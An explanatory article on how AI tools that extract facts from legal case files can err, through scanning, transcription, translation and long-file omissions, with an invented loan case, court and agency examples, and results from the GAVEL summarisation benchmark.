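# AI reading of legal case files: how extracted facts go wrong and how people check them before a decision

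## What it means for an AI to read a case file

AI reading of case files means using software to find, list or summarise the facts in a legal case for the person who has to decide it. Courts, tribunals and government agencies have started using it in the 2020s, mostly where many people are waiting for rulings on asylum, disability benefits and similar claims. Lawyers call the work of these bodies adjudication, which means deciding a person's claim or dispute by applying legal rules to the facts established in the case. The decision-maker is the person responsible for the result, whether a judge, a tribunal member, an arbitrator or an official. Bodies that use the software generally stress that a person still decides and that the software does only part of the reading.

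An AI tool that reads case files produces statements about what the documents contain, and anyone with the documents and enough time can check those statements against them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a different kind of tool, risk scores that predict from a few recorded traits, such as age and criminal history, whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Nobody can check those predictions on the day of the hearing.

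### The file and its readers

The case file, also called the record, is all the documents on which a decision may rest. In a civil claim it holds the pleadings (each side's formal statement of its case), witness statements, transcripts and exhibits. A disability file is mostly medical. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits, said in slides for a National Academies workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), that it needs laboratory findings and clinical signs, doctors' opinions, evidence over time, and reports from the claimant and third parties. Some of this reaches the agency by automated data exchange or upload, and some still comes by post or fax. Veterans who claim disability compensation submit hundreds and sometimes thousands of pages, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the US military.

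The decision-maker needs only a narrow part of this material. For an adult claimant, the SSA asks up to five questions in order. Is the person earning above a set limit ($1,690 a month in 2026 for most people)? Do they have a severe impairment that has lasted or is expected to last at least twelve months, or is expected to end in death? Does it match or equal a condition on the agency's list? If not, can they still do their past work? If they can't, can they adjust to other work? For the second question, only objective medical evidence from an accepted kind of clinician can establish that an impairment exists. The claimant's own account of symptoms or a diagnosis alone is not enough. So if a reader notes "back pain", the decision-maker also has to know who reported it, when, and on what basis.

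Few decision-makers do all of this reading themselves. Many judges have law clerks, usually junior lawyers, who read the papers and write a memo. Asylum offices have caseworkers. In the SSA's system, state offices gather the medical evidence and make the first decision, and a federal administrative law judge hears the appeal. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, staff attorneys review the file and draft the decision. The War Horse reported that the board recently raised the quota for its top attorneys from three drafts a week to four. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who had left the board, warned that exhausted colleagues would miss things in files that can take days or weeks to read properly. Decision-makers relied on other people's reading, with its mistakes, long before AI, so the realistic alternative to an AI summary is often a hurried colleague's summary rather than a judge's own careful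 reading.

### A small invented file

Suppose a lender called Tarn Loans sues a borrower called Dana Orme, and the law lets a lender sue only after it has sent a default notice (a formal warning about missed payments) to the borrower's current address. The case file has eight sentences.

1. Claim form, 5 June 2024: "Tarn Loans lent Ms Orme £4,000 on 3 March 2024, and she has repaid £1,000."
2. Claim form: "In a telephone call on 13 March 2024 Ms Orme agreed to pay an arrangement fee of £250."
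3. Defence: "Ms Orme admits the loan as stated but denies that she agreed to any fee."
4. Ms Orme's witness statement: "I did not receive a default notice at any time before Tarn sued me."
5. Witness statement of Tarn's clerk: "I posted the default notice to 14 Mill Lane on 7 May 2024."
6. Exhibit A, account statement, 1 June 2024: "Balance due, including the fee: £3,250."
7. Exhibit B, letter from Tarn, 19 June 2024: "Our statement of 1 June left out a payment of £400 that Ms Orme made on 30 May; the correct balance is £2,850."
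8. Exhibit C, letter from a landlord: "Ms Orme moved out of 14 Mill Lane on 28 April 2024."

A judge would want ten facts from it.

| No. | Fact to extract | Correct entry | Sentence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount of the loan | £4,000 | 1, 3 | Both sides agree |
| 2 | Date of the loan | 3 March 2024 | 1, 3 | Both sides agree |
| 3 | Date of the alleged telephone call | 13 March 2024 | 2 | Tarn's allegation |
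| 4 | Agreement to a £250 fee | Tarn alleges it, Orme denies it | 2, 3 | In dispute |
| 5 | Total repaid | £1,400 | 1, 7 | Tarn's figures, after its correction |
| 6 | Date of the £400 payment | 30 May 2024 | 7 | Tarn's statement |
| 7 | Balance, including the fee | £2,850, replacing £3,250 | 6, 7 | Tarn's corrected figure |
| 8 | Posting of the default notice | 7 May 2024, to 14 Mill Lane | 5 | Clerk's evidence |
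| 9 | Receipt of the default notice | Orme says she did not receive it | 4 | Orme's evidence |
| 10 | Date Orme left 14 Mill Lane | 28 April 2024 | 8 | Landlord's evidence |

This short file is easy to misread in several ways. Two dates in March differ by one digit. Sentence 2 is worded as a fact but is only one side's allegation. The meaning of sentence 4 depends on the word "not". An entry of £3,250 would accurately copy Exhibit A, but that figure was already wrong when Tarn issued the statement, and only the letter of 19 June shows the error. The total repaid isn't stated anywhere, so a reader has to add £1,000 and £400 from two different documents. Tarn's whole claim could fail because the notice went to an address Ms Orme had already left, but establishing that depends on a landlord's letter that mentions neither the loan nor the notice.

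### The terms

*Fact extraction* means taking stated facts out of text and putting them into named fields, a list or a summary, as in filling in the third column of the table. A *summary* presents the facts in connected prose. For example, "Tarn claims £2,850 from Ms Orme, who admits the loan but disputes a £250 fee" is accurate but leaves out the notice.

Most current extraction tools use a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model that produces text by predicting it from the text it receives. Given the eight sentences and the question "Did Ms Orme agree to the fee?", a good LLM would produce something like "Tarn says so; she denies it." The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At 500 tokens a page, a 3,000-page medical file comes to 1.5 million tokens, too many for a window of one million.

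Errors in the output fall into three groups. An *omission* is an important fact in the file that is missing from the output, as when a list of facts has no entry for Ms Orme's move. A *misreading* is an incorrect account of something in the file, as when the output dates the loan 13 March or gives the fee as agreed. A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the file, such as "Ms Orme missed three payments."

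An error matters more when it concerns a *material fact*, one that could change the outcome if it were different. The date of Ms Orme's move is material, but whether she paid the £400 on 30 or 31 May is not.

Two ratios measure how well a tool extracts facts. *Precision* is the share of the extracted facts that are right, and *recall* is the share of the facts it should have extracted that it got right. Suppose a tool returns eight entries for the Orme file and six are right. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Now suppose a better tool returns nine entries, all correct, and leaves out only the tenth row. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%, but a judge who relied on the list might well rule for the wrong side. Both ratios count every fact equally, even though some facts matter more than others in law.

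### From the page to the decision-maker

The work usually goes through five steps, though products differ and some merge two of them.

The first step is to make the text machine-readable. Software has to turn scanned pages into characters and recorded speech into a transcript before any model can process them. The Social Security Administration (SSA) converted its medical files into searchable text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has digitised more than 1.2 billion documents of claims evidence, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*. The SSA's *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025) described a nationwide system that records hearings and transcribes them with generative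 AI.

Next, the software selects passages, because the whole file may not fit into the context window or may cost too much to process. The later steps receive only these passages. The VA's Smart Search does a similar job for human readers by letting staff scan an evidence folder for relevant documents. In the Orme file, a search for "default notice" would find sentences 4 and 5. It would miss sentence 8, which shares no words with the query and is connected to it only through the address in sentence 5.

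The tool then extracts facts into fields or summarises the file in prose. An empty field shows the reader that something is missing, but a summary can leave out a fact and still read as smoothly.

The fourth step is the check. Software may compare the output with the source, or a person may do so before anyone relies on it, which is called human verification. Both are faster if each fact has a source link, which points to the passage it came from. For row 7 of the table, the link should lead to both Tarn's letter and the account statement. Some checks come later and examine the decision. According to the Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of its AI, the agency's Insight tool analyses the text of disability decisions together with other case data and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems.

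The last step is the hand-over, when the decision-maker may get a summary sheet, a timeline or a screen of completed fields, generally with the file still available. Sandra Flint, a VA official, told Congress that the decision-maker can go and find a veteran's data if some of it appears to be missing from the tool's output, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). This check depends on the decision-maker suspecting that something is missing.

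The five steps can involve legal judgment as well as clerical work. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, separate legal tasks, such as reviewing or summarising documents, from legal judgments, such as deciding who is liable, and note that a lawyer can review and correct the output of a legal task before it does harm. Real systems can combine the two. Margarita Devlin, another VA official, told the same hearing that claims staff see on-screen messages such as "this has been satisfied", for instance on whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. To produce that message, the tool has to find a fact and apply a rule to it.

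### Who uses such tools, and the backlogs behind them

The VA's system is probably the clearest example of the whole pipeline. Its Automated Decision Support tool, in use since December 2021, collects a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary, according to KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University. If the tool finds too little evidence, it orders a medical examination before a human rater sees the claim. By April 2026 the VA was using the tool for about 50,000 decisions a month, and it plans to extend it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026) told Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that the VA also plans to use AI to gather and structure medical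 data that vary in format and quality. Another program, which would have proposed a disability rating for staff to approve, is on indefinite hold.

The VA uses AI to read claim files because of their volume. It says it decided a record 3.11 million disability claims in fiscal 2026 (Keller, 2026, *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*). Its backlog, meaning claims older than 125 days, passed 400,000 in 2024 and had fallen below 76,000 by spring 2026. A former director of the VA's automation work told The War Horse that the stretch from gathering and digesting the evidence to giving the veteran a decision took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. In testimony quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Devlin said the benefit is that staff have the information in front of them "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical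 records". The tool cannot account for all of the drop in the backlog, since the VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024 and then imposed overtime.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a tool named IMAGEN to turn the clinical text in applicants' health records into data, so that adjudicators can find the relevant visits, reports and test results more easily (ACT-IAC, *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*). A federal fund put just under $2 million into IMAGEN and related systems from October 2024. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* cites complex records, limited staff and a growing backlog as the reasons. First-time claims awaiting a decision peaked at over 1.26 million in June 2024 and then fell to 865,000 (Social Security Administration, 2025), but rose again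 to 911,000 on 30 September 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*, 2026). Pending appeal hearings rose over the preceding year from about 281,000 to 358,000. The state offices that make the first decisions lost 8.5% of their employees in fiscal 2026, according to the inspector general's review (Foster, *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, 2026).

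British tribunals are under similar pressure. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counted 887,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, the most since 2013. Over twelve months, the open caseload had grown by 48% in the immigration and asylum chamber and by 63% in social security and child support. *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports 90,341 open asylum appeals, more than 17 times the level at the start of the decade. The Home Office, which makes the first decision on asylum claims, has tried using LLMs to summarise asylum interviews. On appeal, immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, but the rules forbid using it for analysis. Training materials described in Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* encourage judges to generate case outlines, summaries of the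 evidence bundle, timelines and lists of the issues in dispute. The courts service told Eastern Eye that the tool is mainly for transcribing decisions that judges dictate and is not used to weigh evidence.

Trial courts have begun using AI too. One in Los Angeles has an AI tool for default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who never answered the claim. In England and Wales, 80,200 Crown Court cases and 379,400 magistrates' cases were outstanding at the end of 2025, and the government announced AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Court, subject to testing, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*.

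The VA has used the tool longest, and whether faster reading has reduced accuracy there is disputed. KSL reported that the share of decisions senior reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% in fiscal 2021 to 35% in fiscal 2026. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and that more errors surface because four times as many veterans now ask for such a review. More reviews alone would explain a higher number of returned decisions, but not a higher share. However, the published figures do not separate the tool's mistakes from those of staff, many of whom are new, so the rise does not prove that the tool is at fault.

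The department's own accuracy figures also need careful reading. In April 2026 it told Congress that it gets 94% of individual medical issues right, while a member of the committee pointed out that it gets only 83% of whole claims right. Flint prefers the first measure because, under the second, one wrong issue makes the entire claim count as wrong. The two figures are compatible. If every claim had three issues and errors were independent, 94% accuracy on each issue would leave about 83% of claims free of error (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83). By the same arithmetic, if a ruling rests on ten extracted facts and each has a 94% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 54% of the time.

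## Errors that enter before the reading starts: scanning, transcription and translation

An extraction tool can copy its source text exactly and still give the decision-maker a false fact, because that text may already differ from the paper page, the recording or the statement in its original language. Most later checks compare the tool's output with that text and rarely go back to the original.

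### Scanning

Optical character recognition (OCR) is software that turns a picture of a page into characters that a computer can search. To measure its mistakes, researchers take a correct transcription and count the smallest number of changes that would turn the software's output into it. A change can be a substitution (S), a deletion (D) or an insertion (I). The character error rate is

CER = (S + D + I) / N

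where N is the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same sum with words in place of characters.

Both rates give every error the same weight. In the invented Orme file, the landlord's letter reads "Ms Orme moved out of 14 Mill Lane on 28 April 2024." Here are two possible scans of it.

| OCR output | Changes needed | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Orrne rnoved out of 14 Mill Lane on 28 Apri1 2024. | 5 | 9.8% | 25% |
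| Ms Orme moved out of 74 Mill Lane on 28 April 2024. | 1 | 2.0% | 8.3% |

The first scan has five times as many character errors as the second, but anyone can see what the text should be. The errors in the second scan remove the fact on which Ms Orme's defence depends, since Tarn sent its notice to number 14. One remedy is to count errors in important items separately. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026), a comparison of automated phone negotiators, reports a separate error rate for sums of money because mistakes in them can be costly. A court could do the same for dates, addresses and names.

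Older OCR programs recognise the shapes of characters, so they tend to confuse characters that look alike. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take in an image and generate text by predicting it, much as an LLM does. Where the ink is faint, such a model can supply a word that fits the sentence but is not the one on the page.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, compared older text-recognition programs with vision-language models on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, mostly typed reports scanned from microfilm. Because the archive is sensitive, they used only models that they could run on their own machines, a constraint many courts would share. On the median page, the older program Tesseract had a character error rate of 11.9% and a word error rate of 29.6%. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had rates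 of 1.7% and 5.0%, but its mean character error rate was 11.2% because a few pages went badly wrong. Some models skipped whole regions of a page. Others began repeating text, often at long rows of dots, which are common on official forms.

The more worrying mistakes had little effect on the error rates. Models added people to lists of names even when the print was clear. They also replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, mostly in legible passages. On a patch with no readable text, most models wrote plausible words despite instructions to mark such text as illegible. The words differed between models, so it may help to run two models and have a person check the page wherever they disagree.

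Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested whether models also change text that is clearly legible. They took web pages in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and produced 1,455 clean page images for 15 systems to transcribe. In one condition they shuffled the letters inside English words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". The older OCR programs never restored the original word. The document-reading model olmOCR-2-7B restored 58.6% of the shuffled words and Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.4%. Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so not every vision-language model has this problem. Scrambled words are rare in real case files, but unusual surnames and reference numbers are also improbable text, and a misspelling can be evidence of who wrote a document.

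Stamps and redactions hide characters. In the closest test of this problem, *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and similar documents. Their rules required a model to copy the clear characters, flag unclear ones that a person could still make out, and leave a gap for the rest. The base models sometimes made up text for the gap instead. After the researchers trained a small model to follow the rules, its accuracy was about 28 percentage points above that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. A stamp across a date poses the same problem. For a redaction, the model should note that someone removed text. If it inserts a plausible name instead, the fabrication would look like part of the record.

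Software can misread a table even when it recognises every character correctly. If it reads the columns of an account statement in the wrong order, it can put a £400 payment beside the wrong date. Handwriting is also difficult, particularly for older programs, which often need adapting to a new writing style. If a program misses a short handwritten note in the margin of a typed page, the error rate hardly changes, even if that note is the only place where a doctor recorded when the symptoms began.

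In the Orme case, because "14" was misread as "74", a search for "14 Mill Lane" no longer finds the landlord's letter. If the tool reads the letter anyway, it reports that Ms Orme left 74 Mill Lane on 28 April 2024, which matches the scanned text. Quote matching, an automatic check that the quoted words appear in the source, would find no error. Neither would a second LLM comparing the entry with the text, a clerk whose source link opens the same text, or auditors working from it. The judge would see a letter about another address and find that Tarn sent its notice to the right place. A very attentive reader might wonder why the landlord was writing about number 74, and Ms Orme would certainly know it was wrong. Otherwise, only the image of the page can reveal the mistake, which is a good reason for source links to open the image.

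### Transcription

Speech recognition software turns a recording into text, and the word error rate measures its accuracy in the same way. Ireland's Courts Service tried a system on recordings from courthouses around the country, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, and the service reported an error rate of 2.2%. (The figures don't quite match, since 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%.) At 150 words a minute, a five-hour sitting has 45,000 words, so a rate of 2.2% would mean nearly a thousand errors.

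Error rates are far higher on bad audio. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 32.4% on police body-camera footage with noise and people talking over each other. That test used only 484 words, too few to estimate the rate for police recordings in general.

Speech recognition errors are also more common in rare words. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found that on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones. Rare words in a case file include surnames, villages and medicines, which are often what a decision-maker needs. Given the same recordings, two other recognisers between them got just over half of the words the first one missed. Comparing a second transcript could therefore reveal many of these errors, though the second recogniser may also be guessing from context.

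The speaker's language and accent also matter. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of current dictation systems, Google's Gemini got 2.1% of words wrong in quiet English and 7.8% in a pool of other languages, not counting missing or extra words. The evidence on accents within English is less clear. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) classified more than 3,000 errors that a leading commercial system made on everyday speech from north-east England, which earlier work had shown to be difficult for such software. The Irish service, however, found poor audio a much bigger obstacle than regional accents. The error rate for a particular witness may be several times the average across all speakers.

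Speech recognition can also invent whole sentences. Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, is still the usual choice for developers who want free software. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which researchers used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Long pauses made inventions more likely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that when Barański and colleagues gave a later version of Whisper clips with no speech, it produced text for 40.3% of them. Newer systems also invent text. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of deliberately difficult audio,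 people marked the inventions by hand and found them in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips, depending on the model. Witnesses pause, especially when they are distressed, and someone reading the transcript could mistake a sentence invented during a pause for testimony.

One wrongly transcribed word can change a suspect's legal position. *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan in which the government supplied an AI transcript of an interview with an arrested man. In the transcript, the man said, "But I need to have an attorney here." Under US law, police must stop asking questions when a suspect clearly requests a lawyer. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard a question, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" An AI summary of the transcript would have reported a request for a lawyer and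 supported it with a quotation that matched the transcript.

A transcript can record the right words but attribute them to the wrong speaker. In July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals complained about an official transcript that attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff. It also got witnesses' and lawyers' names wrong. *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that the judges suspected generative AI. They were still able to decide the appeal, since a lawyer can tell that an objection didn't come from the bailiff. Software that sorts statements by speaker might miss the mistake, and the ordinary word error rate would not reveal it, because it measures only whether the words are correct.

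Courts differ in how far they let people rely on machine transcripts. A Virginia court gives them to parties for information only. It found one from a custody trial "replete with errors" and in May 2026 refused to release it to a writer (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial*, 2026). The Irish system is meant for finding passages in long recordings, and the service tells users to check the text against the audio. In Britain, immigration judges are testing Justice Transcribe, a government tool that turns live speech into case notes. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Sackman (2026) said that any wider use would need human review and a decision on the transcripts' status as evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims* announced a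 study of whether the tool can meet the accuracy standards for Crown Court transcripts.

The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists less manual note-taking among the benefits of the immigration pilot. Taking fewer notes saves time, but a judge's own notes are also a separate record of the hearing, and a discrepancy between them and the transcript is one of the few things that would prompt someone to check the recording.

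### Translation

A decision-maker who doesn't know the original language is unlikely to spot a translation error. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages, worked with a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US court had denied. The woman had told interviewers that she was alone during one event, but her written statement in English seemed to mention other people. Mirkhail checked the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

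Asylum decisions often depend on whether a person's accounts agree with one another, so a mistranslation can create an inconsistency that causes a claim to fail. An AI tool checking this woman's file for inconsistencies would have reported one and linked to two English passages that do conflict. A person checking those passages would have confirmed the finding.

Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* describes applications in which software translated names as months, gave the wrong time frames or mixed up pronouns. A name mistranslated as a month could easily end up in a date field. These examples come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators to which Mirkhail also belongs. The network has a stake in the subject and sees the cases that people bring to it. Its evidence therefore shows that such errors happen and can be serious, but not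 how common they are.

For *MILPaC* (2023), law students examined machine translations of legal texts into Indian languages. Most of the errors by one system, IndicTrans, were minor punctuation errors, but it often mistranslated legal terms. It turned "confidentiality rings", meaning groups of people who may see secret documents, into Bengali syllables that sound roughly like "consensibility denticality ring". A Bengali reader would notice that mistake, but mistakes that read smoothly are more dangerous. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) collected mistranslated Arabic posts about mental health and found that the usual automatic quality scores do not penalise errors that change the meaning. Both tests are older than today's best models, which probably make fewer mistakes, but the fluent mistakes that remain are no easier to notice.

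Someone who reads both languages can catch these errors, ideally before the translation enters the file. The court in Orange County, California, adapted a commercial tool to legal vocabulary and hired certified translators to check its Spanish and Vietnamese output, according to the State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in state courts. If nobody checks the translation at the start, a reviewer can still correct it later, provided the file contains the original statement or a recording of the person speaking. With only the English text, even a bilingual judge could not tell that "we" in the translation was "I" in the original.

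## Long files and the facts that are left out

Facts can be left out just because a file is long, even when the scanning, transcription and translation are perfect. Suppose the Orme case file grew to 600 pages of account records, call transcripts and letters, with the landlord's letter on page 412. At 500 tokens a page, the file would be 300,000 tokens long. Developers have roughly five ways to process a file this long with an LLM, and any of them can miss the letter.

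### Five ways to read 600 pages

The simplest way to extract facts is to put the whole file into the context window and ask for them. The model has every document available, but it still has to choose a few dozen facts from 300,000 tokens. The landlord's letter looks like background, so the model may well leave it out.

If the file is too long for the window, the software can cut the excess, which developers call truncation. Some programs keep the beginning of the file, some keep the beginning of each document, and some remove the middle. With a window of 128,000 tokens, a program that kept only the beginning of the file would stop around page 256. The summary would look ordinary, and unless the developer had added a warning, the judge wouldn't know that it covered less than half of the file.

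Chunk-by-chunk reading avoids the cut. The software splits the file into pieces of, say, 16,000 tokens (32 pages) and gives them to the model in order, each time with the list of facts found so far. The model adds to the list or corrects it. The model reaches page 412 this way, but by then the clerk's statement about posting the notice may be ten pieces back. If the list doesn't record the address on the notice, nothing prompts the model to note that Ms Orme had left that address. A wrong entry from an early piece can also stay on the list to the end.

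Passage search gives the model only the matching parts of the file. If it looks for the words "default notice", it misses the letter. Some searches compare meanings instead, using software that turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages about similar things. That helps when one document uses "moved out" and another uses "vacated", but it doesn't help much here, because a letter about a tenancy isn't similar in meaning to a question about a default notice.

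An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses its own next step, such as opening a document, searching for a phrase or writing down a fact. It could read the address in the clerk's statement, search for "14 Mill Lane" and find the landlord's letter. A system that runs only one search can't follow up on the address. But the agent also chooses when to stop, and it may stop before opening the letter.

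### A script that read only the first pages

A clear example of truncation comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), although the documents were contracts rather than case files. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a script that used an LLM to extract details from VA contracts and then pick out those the VA could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code, which gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document (about 2,500 words) in both steps. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

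The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. One covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices, but the model missed this. It marked every field "not found" and flagged the contract because it had no evidence of direct clinical support.

Besides the truncation, the instructions were so vague that the model flagged internet service, and it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia and the VA both said that staff reviewed the list before anyone cancelled a contract. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, though this doesn't prove that the script was the reason. VA staff could use what they knew about hospitals to check the list, such as what a ceiling lift is for,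 but a judge reading a summary of a stranger's file has little knowledge to check it against.

### GAVEL: 100 lawsuits and 12 models

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) reports the most detailed test on real lawsuits. The researchers used the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website where legal experts spend one to four hours summarising each US case. They chose 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, or very roughly 65 to 1,000 pages. Most of the lawsuits began in 2025, which made them less likely to be in the models' training data. Twelve models summarised each case. When a file was too long for a model's context window, the researchers trimmed the end of every document in proportion.

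The scoring rests on a checklist of 26 items that legal experts had designed for an earlier study. It includes the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought, court rulings, settlement terms and the factual basis of the claim, and the models saw its definitions in their instructions. For each item, an LLM pulls the relevant values out of the model's summary and the expert's summary, and then compares them. On an item with one value, such as the judge's name, a match scores 1, a partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0. On an item with several values, the evaluator pairs them off. If the expert lists four rulings and the model lists three, two of which match, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4. The two combine into a single figure:

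F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, F1 is 0.57. For the checklist score, the researchers pool the values from all 26 items, so items with many values count for more.

Experts also include facts that fit none of the 26 items. The researchers call these residual facts and found them in 78% of the expert summaries. The overall score adds them, along with a rating of how closely the writing style resembles the expert's:

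Overall = 0.9 × [(1 − r) × checklist + r × residual] + 0.1 × style

Here r is the share of the expert's summary that the residual facts take up, about 11% on average.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, with 55.4 out of 100. On the checklist, it had 66.6% precision, 55.3% recall and an F1 of 59.1. Ten of the twelve models had precision about ten points or more above recall, so they left out more than they got wrong. The gap was wider for longer cases. Gemini's F1 fell by about a tenth between the shortest and the longest cases, entirely because its recall fell.

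| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32,000-token cases | 512,000-token cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Recall | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Length of its summary | 405 words | 560 words |
| Length of the expert's summary | 470 words | 1,339 words |

The last two rows suggest that Gemini's problem was partly in writing the summary. The experts nearly tripled the length of their summaries for the longest cases, while Gemini added about 150 words. A large context window also didn't guarantee a fuller summary. On the longest cases, GPT-4.1, whose window could hold the entire file, had a recall of 39.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 received only about two fifths of the file and reached 41.9%, with a summary of almost the same length. This comparison is rough because they are different models.

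Some items were much easier than others. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, 0.83 on whether the case was a class action and 0.80 on the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three settlement items. The settlement scores come from only 8 of the 100 cases, because the rest had no settlement terms, and settlements tend to appear once, near the end of the documents. The scores on court rulings and on the factual basis, meaning the events and evidence behind a claim, are probably more worrying for adjudication. The five best models scored only about 0.4 to 0.5 on these.

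### Reading in pieces and sending an agent

Chunk-by-chunk extraction recovered many of the missing facts, raising recall by 28.2 points on average compared with the summaries of the five best models. The gain was 13.9 points for basic case information, 34.6 for the factual basis, 36.6 for settlements and 45.9 for related cases. Some of this must come from the format, since a list of facts, unlike a summary, can be as long as it needs to be.

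Dou and colleagues also built an agent with six tools. It can list the documents, read up to 10,000 tokens of one, search for a text pattern, look at the checklist, add an entry, or replace one. Every entry needs a verbatim quotation with its document and location. To stop the agent's history from filling the context window, the software rebuilds the prompt after each action, keeping the five latest results in full and reducing up to 95 earlier ones to short notes such as "read 3,000 tokens". Twenty-six agents with one checklist item each did better than a single agent looking for all of them. The agent mostly searched for patterns when it ran on GPT-oss 20B, and mostly opened documents and read them when it ran on Qwen3 30B-A3B.

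The researchers compared three ways of filling in the 26-item checklist directly from the documents of 40 cases, a total of 1,040 items per method.

| Way of reading | Model | Checklist score | Boxes filled where the expert's summary had nothing | Boxes left empty where the expert's summary had something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, one question per item | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | 107 | 49 |
| Agents, one per item | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5 | 102 | 39 |
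| Chunk by chunk | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8 | 188 | 15 |

The agents nearly matched GPT-4.1 with a much smaller model and 36% fewer tokens. Chunk-by-chunk reading scored worst, mainly because wrong values stayed on the list from one chunk to the next, but it also left the fewest boxes empty. A judge can check a doubtful entry by following its source link but has no such way to find a missing one, so the lowest-scoring method might be the most useful of the three in court, provided the list stays short enough to check.

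### Why a score of 59 doesn't mean 41% errors

These scores measure agreement with one expert's summary, so they shouldn't be read as error rates. In one case, about a Palestinian woman in immigration detention in Texas, the expert's summary stops at 1 July 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both reported that the district judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge on 16 July. If that is in the court documents, it is correct and important, but it lowers the models' precision because the expert's summary doesn't include it. Recall has a similar weakness, since an expert writing for the website's readers may include details that a judge wouldn't need.

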